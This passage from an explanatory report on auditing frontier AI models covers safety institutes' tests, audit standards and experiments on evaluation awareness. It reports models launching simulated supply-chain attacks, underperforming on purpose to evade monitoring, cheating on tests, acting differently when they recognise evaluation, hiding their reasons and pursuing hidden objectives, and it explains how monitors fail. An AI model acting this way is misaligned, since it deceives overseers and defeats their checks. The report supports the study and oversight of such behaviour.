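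OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at that level and lists the precautions the company took. OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of the model, isolated its development work more strictly, and began monitoring the model for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools, including for outside customers. OpenAI set the threshold, judged the model against it and chose the safeguards. AISI's result independently supports the judgement about the model's ability, but AISI had turned the safeguards off, so the result doesn't show how well they work.

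### A test before the launch

AISI also examined GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would attack systems outside its assigned task. Petri, a language-model tool, simulated everything the model touched, so no real systems were at risk. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) gives the rate in the headline *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

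OpenAI's testing suggests that Astra oversteps less than GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's suggests that it oversteps more. In OpenAI's simulation, based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be right, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI gave Astra a hacking exercise and switched off the filters designed to block such attacks. An auditor would want to know how often customers give the model each kind of task.

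AISI published its account on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. Testing before release and publishing afterwards lets the developer act on the findings before launch, but it helps customers much less.

### When a test finds nothing

A successful attack proves that a model can carry it out under the test conditions, but a failed one might mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. AISI has found that elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, makes a large difference. It reports that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent speed of progress in the field.

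The Zero Energy times show how misleading a time limit could be. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes, so it would have failed all twelve runs if AISI had stopped them after five hours. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few attempts, but AISI could have used the exact formula behind it, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), to report correctly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model succeeds in at most 22 per cent of five-hour attempts. Without the time limit, the model succeeded every time, and by the same reasoning its true success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent.

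The number of attempts also affects what a test finds. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts at a task. A tester who makes 12 attempts has a 54 per cent chance of seeing them all fail, and would then record that the model cannot do the task. A criminal who makes 100 attempts, which would cost $5,000 at $50 each, has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

GPT-6 Astra may be a real example. According to a summary on Plushcap, independent evaluators found that it could not compromise fully hardened targets in certain tests. In AISI's December report, the same model got into a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the targets differed and the tools and time may have too. But a company would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier finding that the model could not break into hardened networks.

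Testers can make a negative result more informative by repeatedly doubling the computing power and checking whether the results keep improving. If performance levels off well before the limit, more effort of the same kind would probably not have helped. They can also run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. If they miss it there, failing to find it in a new model is very weak evidence that the ability is absent. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments.

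Zero Energy has become a better test since the Astra models solved it. Its designers had planted no route into the network, so if every model had failed, nobody could have known whether the models were weak or the network was impossible to enter. Now that testers know a way in exists, a failure by the next model will be stronger evidence that the model is weak.

Positive results also need checking, because a model can pass a test without having the skill being tested. It might, for example, find the answer in a file that the testers left behind. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts of the successful runs.

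A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could do badly in evaluations without being detected. More time and better tools do not solve this problem, which is one reason auditors ask for more access than just sending a model questions.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
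| Queries to the public product | Set questions and tasks as a user would | How the product behaved during the test, with its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards off | Set the same tasks without filters | What the model can do if the safeguards fail |
| Model internals | Retrain a copy, or examine the calculations behind an answer | Evidence of abilities or aims that ordinary questions do not bring out |
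| Training records | Check which data and rewards the developer used, and when | Whether the developer trained the model on the test material |
| Staff and documents | Interview staff, read minutes, inspect access lists and incident files | Whether the company follows its own safety procedures |

Auditors who can examine a model's internals may still not get an answer, because the methods for interpreting internals are imperfect. Researchers have tested these methods by hiding an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it.

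An auditor with full access to the model would still need what the last row of the table lists. OpenAI, for example, states that Astra models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally, and that it paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards. To check the first claim, an auditor would take the company's list of internal projects that used Astra, draw a sample, and compare the date of each project's first use with the date of the evaluation. This is a test of controls, like the one on income checks in the housing benefit audit. The list would have to come from the computing records, because a list drawn up by project managers might leave out the projects that broke the rule.

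### The Commission's powers

The European Commission can require access that the two institutes have to negotiate. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a risk of large-scale harm, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for API access or the source code.

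Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for refusing access to the Commission's evaluators.

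| | What it can demand | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Only what the developer agrees to | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Only what the developer agrees to | No |
| European Commission | Information, documents and access to the model | It does not approve releases, but can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract allows | No, unless the developer has made release depend on the result |

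These powers are mainly useful once a model is on the market. A developer does not need a licence from the Commission to launch a model, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before launch. Developers of the most capable models must test them and document the tests, and the Commission can request that documentation. But the Commission has no general right to examine a model while the developer can still change it, whereas AISI may see one at that stage.

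The boundary between voluntary and compulsory review is also less clear in practice than in law. Ticong reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, to selected US organisations after a US government review. A government with no formal power over releases can still influence a company that wants its goodwill or contracts.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

All three public bodies concentrate on models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this focus is too narrow because harm can also come from unreleased models, stolen model files or bad management decisions. They propose that outside auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

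The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Treating the Zero Energy result as a verdict on OpenAI's public product would be an error of this kind.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the organisation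 more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Level 4 is a very demanding standard. INTOSAI holds that no audit gives absolute assurance, and even a sound audit can miss carefully concealed fraud, so Level 4 is probably best understood as a research goal. The lower levels are more useful now, because a company that says "independent experts tested our model" would also have to say how much those experts could see.

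The proposal includes some familiar safeguards. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions, and auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The full report might go to the board and in some cases a regulator, with a redacted version for the public.

### Private or government auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to do most of this work. They doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and speed. Companies already let financial auditors and security testers see confidential material under strict terms, so the arrangement would not be new to them. Several co-authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which gives some of them an interest in the outcome.

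Auditors may not be independent if the companies they audit pick and pay them, as employers do in New York's hiring audits. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies cannot shop around, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditor and developer. It also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies, would oversee them. The government would approve its standards, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation.

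Recent events in Washington support the doubts about government. The US centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. One director lasted days in April, and the next lasted a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

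The centre still publishes some of its work, although the same report states that the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST lists a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2. Reports on new American models appear to be missing. One possible reason is the centre's remit, which makes it the industry's main contact in government, an evaluator of the industry's products and a defender of US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

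The case for government auditors is nevertheless strong. Only a government can give an examiner a legal right of entry. A private auditor whose client withholds a file can refuse to give an opinion, but cannot go and get it. Governments also know things about attackers that they will not share with a private firm. AISI, for example, consulted the NCSC when it built its harder networks.

Public bodies can also examine models that no client would pay to have audited. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the US centre has assessed several others whose weights anyone can download. Audits commissioned by developers would leave out most of these models. A single public tester can also test every company's model on the same network. AISI expects to test other developers' models, which would allow comparisons that are hard to make when each company hires a different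 auditor with different tests.

ABC News compares pre-release testing of AI models with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is fair for dangerous abilities, which a tester can measure directly. It works less well for developers' internal controls, because checking those takes months of reading and interviewing at each developer.

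Much of the criticism of the US centre concerns its dependence on ministers and the White House. Public auditors have dealt with this problem before. GAO, for example, works for Congress and examines the executive from outside. A testing institute could have similar protection, with a fixed term for its director, a budget set for several years and a duty to publish. It could then test for dangerous abilities and hold the legal powers, while private firms did the slower work of examining company controls. A public body could recheck a random sample of the firms' work, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

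There is a separate dispute about how much of the testing should be public. Taylor (2026), who set up the US centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public, standardised tools because the ability to check AI is growing more slowly than AI itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith". Anyone can repeat a public test, but a developer can also train a model to pass it. The best compromise is probably to publish the method and some sample tasks, keep the other tasks secret and replace them often.

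### Grading independence and evidence

Auditing codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three things. This table includes two of them.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | Nothing, since it is the agent's own account |
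| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the agent, but not by the company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Changes made after someone has fixed the record |
| 3 | An outside party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | Fabrication before the record is fixed |

On this scale, AISI falls short of the top grade for control because, although OpenAI does not pay it, AISI has no enforceable right of access.

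The remaining grade is for shared technology. Auditors increasingly use AI to read transcripts, and an AI auditor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same faults. If a shared blind spot hides 10 per cent of faults from every copy of a model, and each copy independently misses 20 per cent of the rest, one copy misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28 per cent. Three copies together miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20³, or about 10.7 per cent, and adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. A person who repeats the check, or an AI auditor built from different components, might catch some of the faults in the blind spot.

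The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a well-protected public body using unrelated software gets a 1 if it rests on logs that the company could have edited. Using the lowest grade seems right for evidence, since a forged log can mislead even an honest auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander also report the three separate grades, because the overall grade doesn't show whether an audit is weak in one respect or in all of them.

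They also calculate, from assumptions rather than measurements, that an ordinary internal audit of an agent would report only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. They assume that 90 per cent of the AI auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, and that the internal team reports a fault with a probability of 0.6. Those two assumptions nearly determine the result, since the remaining 10 per cent multiplied by 0.6 is 6 per cent.

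### How a tamper-evident log works

Grade 2 evidence depends on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different code. For a log of an agent's actions, the program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one code is left. A log of 1,024 entries takes ten rounds of pairing. The company sends the final code to an outside witness, perhaps every hour.

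If someone later deletes the line recording that an agent switched off a monitor, the auditor can recalculate the final code from the edited log and see that it differs from the one the witness holds. The witness never has to read the log, so the company does not have to reveal its secrets to the witness.

The method detects changes made to the record after the company sent the code, but not false entries that the software wrote in the first place. Grade 3 therefore requires the record to come from protected hardware that can prove which program produced it.

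Even a perfectly protected record may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that kept hashes of public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, it had stopped at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hashes were correct only for the part the service had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. An agent's log might be impossible to alter and still omit everything the agent did through a tool that nobody had connected to the log.

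### Models that change after the test

Hashes can also show whether a released model is the one an auditor tested. If the auditor records the hash of the model's file and the developer releases a file with the same hash, the two files are identical. A different hash doesn't show how much the model changed, because a trivial adjustment changes the hash as thoroughly as months of retraining. The auditor then has to repeat part of the test to see whether the results still hold.

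A model's name does not reliably identify the version that was tested. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Testing the exact model that is released is not enough either, because the same model can later be used in new products. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Tests of the model by itself could not have covered what such an agent does over a week with access to someone's accounts.

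Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also want automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly, and a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

For an attack test, the finding might be that this version, with these tools and up to $500 of computing per run, did not get into the network in 60 attempts. It would lapse if the developer retrained the model or gave it a new tool. Testers would also need to review it if computing became much cheaper, because $500 would then buy an attacker more computing than the test had allowed. A finding that the model did get in would remain valid through more changes, since extra tools and cheaper computing would only make the attack easier. It would lapse mainly if the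 developer retrained the model or the network's owner closed the route.

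## Experiments on models that recognise a test or misreport their reasons

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met US pollution limits in the laboratory but not on the road. In an official test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software, a "defeat device" under US law, detected these conditions from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel hardly moved. It ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back in ordinary driving.

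In a study published in 2014, West Virginia University researchers drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments that analysed the exhaust. They did the study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that had expected American diesels to be fairly clean. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although it passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly kept within the limit on the road, so the instruments and routes could not explain the Volkswagen's high emissions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of deliberately programming its engines to pass the laboratory test.

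The researchers exposed the difference by measuring the same cars in two settings, without knowing anything about the software. Auditors of language models can copy that design but should expect messier results. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device for one purpose, whereas a language model acquires its habits in training and may behave better or worse in a test than in real use. A model can also answer questions about its own conduct, so auditors have to decide how far to trust its answers.

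### Can models tell a test from real use?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They asked nine models to judge which transcripts came from tests of AI models and which came from real use. They scored the models by AUC, the measure Fazel and colleagues used for the reoffending tool, on which random guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. On transcripts of agents working with tools, the best model scored 0.95.

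*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 results because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

Small design choices matter a good deal. Questions that work well on one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. All the models also tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Taking most of the "real" transcripts from Claude rather than GPT could therefore change how the models rank.

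Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise it unprompted. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding comes from a laboratory called Neo Research, and the models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

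### Recognition without a word about it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually have another language model search this text for remarks about being tested, and publish the rate of such remarks in the system card, the safety document for a new model. Other testers ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, or look for signs of this in its internal calculations.

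| What the testers counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks about a test, in replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Remarks about a test, in Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice, in Anthropic's automated audits | Claude Mythos 5.1: 35% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |
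| Spontaneous remarks about a test, in AISI's tests | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.3% |
| Recognition when asked afterwards, in AISI's tests | Claude Opus 4.5: 12.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.5% |

The figures in the first two rows come from OpenAI's system card for Astra. The forum writer cheema (2026) quotes the Mythos figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) quote the Opus figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

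In the two Opus rows, the later model remarked on being tested almost four-fifths less often than the earlier one, but recognised tests more than three times as often when asked. By itself, a low rate of remarks is therefore weak evidence of low evaluation awareness. Anthropic also describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always put into words.

Experiments on models whose internals anyone can inspect lead to the same conclusion. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six such models. In each one, some part of the internal activity distinguished test questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and a strong internal signal on a question hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. *Evaluation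 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring evaluation awareness and finds that they barely correlate. An auditor who reports that a model is "evaluation-aware" therefore has to say which measurement was used.

Some evaluators have stopped drawing conclusions from the affected tests, much as an auditor disclaims an opinion. Willison (2025) quotes the system card of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model showed many signs of recognising them as tests. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model for the same reason. Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra, did publish its results, but said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

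### When recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a tester has to vary what the model is told about its situation, keep the task fixed, and compare the results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that offered a chance to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's hardly moved, from 57 to 53. An auditor who saw only the 7 per cent would have badly underestimated how often the newer model cheats when it isn't told about the benchmark. But the result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative and softened the post's original title after a reader's comment.

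*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles in long safety tests with agents that faced comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for made a large one. Success rose when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was wrong.

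These tests made the models look less safe than they were in use, whereas Volkswagen's case would lead an auditor to expect tests to make a system look better than it is. The likely explanation is that a model that misjudges the purpose of a test tries to solve the wrong problem. For example, an agent that mistakes an access restriction for a puzzle in a test of skill may try to get round it, whereas in an office it would stop and ask.

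Other evidence is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about a test changed how often it acted covertly, but also one in which doing so had at most a small effect on open models' answers. The clearest individual cases involve cheating on tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes occasions when the model recognised a web-research test and obtained the answers directly.

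AISI could not determine whether the simulated supply-chain attacks that Astra made before its release depended on the model recognising the simulation. Astra's reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a simulation and sometimes correctly identified errors in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave on real networks. But AISI cautioned that other developers' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that behaves badly only when it concludes it is being tested is therefore still dangerous if it sometimes reaches that conclusion in real use.

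The same difficulty affects the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2. A transcript counts towards that figure when an AI judge finds that recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects, fairly, that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. This matters because harmless changes in 43 per cent of transcripts would be less important than the model holding back from sabotage in 2 per cent.

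Leaving out the transcripts that mention a test is a partial remedy. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs, all among the 600 in which it does not mention a test. The misbehaviour rate is 1 per cent overall but 1.7 per cent in those 600, and the second figure is probably closer to its rate in real use. That figure may still be too low if the model often recognised the test without mentioning it. OpenAI made a similar adjustment after finding that Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed tasks. Where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57 per cent fewer, a slightly larger reduction, so stated awareness does not explain its advantage.

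### A model's reasons as testimony

All the figures on models' remarks about tests depend on the models' written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how complete that text is. They asked two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that suggested an answer, such as a person's opinion or a note in the file. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

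Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Explanations that left it out were longer on average than those that included it, so detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on how a company had trained its model than on the model's size. When the hint was someone's opinion, the rate was only 53.9 per cent. A keyword search found hints acknowledged in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an auditor who reads only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

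These percentages are approximate. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the results differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Planted hints are also artificial, and multiple-choice questions often need little written reasoning. But the problem occurs without hints too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. This is like a caseworker answering yes to both "Is this household's income above the limit?" and "Is it below the limit?", with plausible reasons for both. Models that reason at length before answering did better, though not perfectly.

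Progress since then has not been steady. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor.

An auditor can treat a model's written reasoning like an interview with staff, as a claim to check against other evidence. An auditor who reads that the model ignored a warning can look for the action in the log, and one who reads that it checked a claimant's income can look for the query to the tax database. Where no log exists, the auditor can change the input and see whether the answer changes, as the journalists did when they changed the recorded sex of Rotterdam's welfare recipients and recalculated their scores.

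An auditor should give much less weight to what the reasoning leaves out. Suppose a model uses a hint in half of the cases examined and never mentions one that it did not use. If it mentions 25 per cent of the hints it uses, finding no mention lowers the probability that it used one only from 50 to 43 per cent. If it mentions 89.9 per cent, the best rate in Young's experiment, the probability falls to 9 per cent. The auditor therefore cannot tell how informative an omission is without first measuring how often the model mentions the hints it uses, in cases where that use is known.

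### Four teams look for a hidden objective

An audit can also use evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an aim its users would not want, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was.

The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the language model that such programs give higher scores for certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and trained it to include some of them. It then also included others that training had not rewarded. A tester might well have noticed strange recipes, but the teams had to find the common cause.

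| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's internals and its training data | All three found the objective |
| One | Questions to the model only | Did not find it |

The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model into unusual answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. Their success is good evidence that a thorough audit can uncover an aim the auditors do not know in advance. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of access, because only one team had restricted access, and its result could also reflect its skill or luck.

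The training data may be the most important item on the list for a public auditor. In this experiment it contained documents that described the reward model's preferences, so a team that found them had nearly a written record of the cause. A real developer's training data is much larger, and an unwanted aim might arise without any document that describes it. The teams also worked on a model that had deliberately been given a flaw, whereas most auditors start without knowing whether there is one to find.

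### Detection rates of an automated auditor

Four teams and one model are too few to give a detection rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from 2025), investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

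| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from the testing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment of the target's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent did best with tools that only send text to the model. Tools for examining the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but often made results worse with the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent did not always use a good tool, had trouble telling useful evidence from noise, and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence it had. A more capable agent might therefore do better with the same tools.

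The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the tool's advantage was modest and largely vanished after the tougher form of training against disclosure. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of planted behaviour an accidental fault in a commercial model would resemble, so the 58 per cent figure cannot be used to predict the results of real audits.

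The score is also generous. A human auditor who listed ten possible frauds, one of them real, would not have completed an audit. All 56 models had a problem to find, so the experiment cannot show how often the agent would flag a sound model.

The results support combining methods. The agent found one behaviour, undue deference to users, in 17 of 64 runs with chat only and in 41 with the Petri transcripts. It found another, a concern with animal welfare, in 60 runs with chat only and in 37 with the transcripts. If the two approaches fail independently, running each once would find the deference 74 per cent of the time and the animal-welfare concern 97 per cent of the time, compared with 64 and 94 per cent for the better approach alone.

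### Unannounced checks

Inspectors visit care homes without notice so that the staff cannot prepare. Withholding the date of a test does little to hide it from a language model, because the content usually gives it away. Three leading models gave the transcripts from a range of standard tests an average rating above 0.83, on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test).

Unannounced testing still makes it harder for a developer to supply a specially prepared version. An auditor can do this by sending questions from an ordinary account, as the testers of election chatbots did. This is like buying a car from a dealer instead of borrowing one from the manufacturer. It would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars on sale also had the defeat device.

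A stronger version would place test tasks among an agent's real ones. For instance, an agent in a benefit office could receive an invented claim with a forged pay slip. The office would have to prevent any payment on the claim, and each such safeguard makes the task a little less like real work. The auditor would also need the office's consent and a contact there who would keep the test secret.

### Realistic conditions

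OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks is the most thorough attempt so far to make a test resemble real work. The company took past conversations between its staff and a coding agent, removed the last turn, and had the new model, Astra, write its own, while another model simulated the tools. A third model, asked to tell the real ending from the replay, chose Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

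Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Other models had produced that traffic, so the gap partly reflects Astra itself. The method also needs conversations that only the developer holds, so an outside auditor could ask to draw the sample and inspect the simulator but could not build the test alone.

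More realistic tests are less precise. When the European Union added on-road measurement to its approval rules for cars, it at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because portable instruments are less exact and drives vary. Replayed office tasks also vary, which makes small differences between models harder to establish.

Some situations can't be tested both realistically and safely. Replaying office work can't show what a model does when it finds a chance to copy itself outside the company's systems, unless that has already happened. Testers have to invent such scenes, which are the ones models are most likely to find implausible.

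### Evidence from actual use

The portable instruments measured the Volkswagens' emissions in ordinary driving. For AI systems, the equivalent is a sample of real tasks graded by the same rules as the test. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the difference between results on tests and on real tasks. Customers would learn much more from a published figure of this kind than from a test score alone, because they could see how far to trust the score.

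This evidence is available only once the model is in use, though developers can get it sooner by starting with a small group of staff or customers. Auditors may also miss rare behaviour. In OpenAI's replay, Astra received a serious flag in about one task in 1,600. At that rate, an auditor who read 1,000 real tasks would more likely than not see no such case. Automatic monitors can check every task, but they rely partly on the reasoning text, which has the weaknesses already described.

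For a fair comparison, auditors would also need to match individual decisions in tests with similar ones in real use, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the same cars on rollers and then on the road. If agents meet ten access restrictions a day in tests but one a month in real use, a difference in total violations shows only that the work differs.

### Examining a model's internals

Once investigators knew that Volkswagen's cars behaved differently on the road than in tests, engineers could find the code responsible in the engine software. A language model has no such section of code, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that researchers are still working out how to read.

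Donnelly and colleagues tested current methods on a research model they built, which adds a particular mark to its answer when it recognises a test but seldom mentions the test in its reasoning. The mark let them check each method's predictions. They tried ten statistical probes, 22 readings from a second technique, and a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. None could reliably predict from the research model's internals whether it would add the mark, even though it relied on fairly obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

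A method that works poorly on one research model may work better on another, and developers have more tools for studying their own systems than outsiders do. But Anthropic's 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 depends on an AI investigator's reading of the model's internals, and before relying on it, an auditor would ask how the same procedure performs on a model where the answer is known. Until a method passes that check, its output can help an auditor choose which transcripts to read, but finding no sign of test recognition does not prove that the model mistook the test for real work.

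## Accident investigators reconstruct a fatal crash by a self-driving test car

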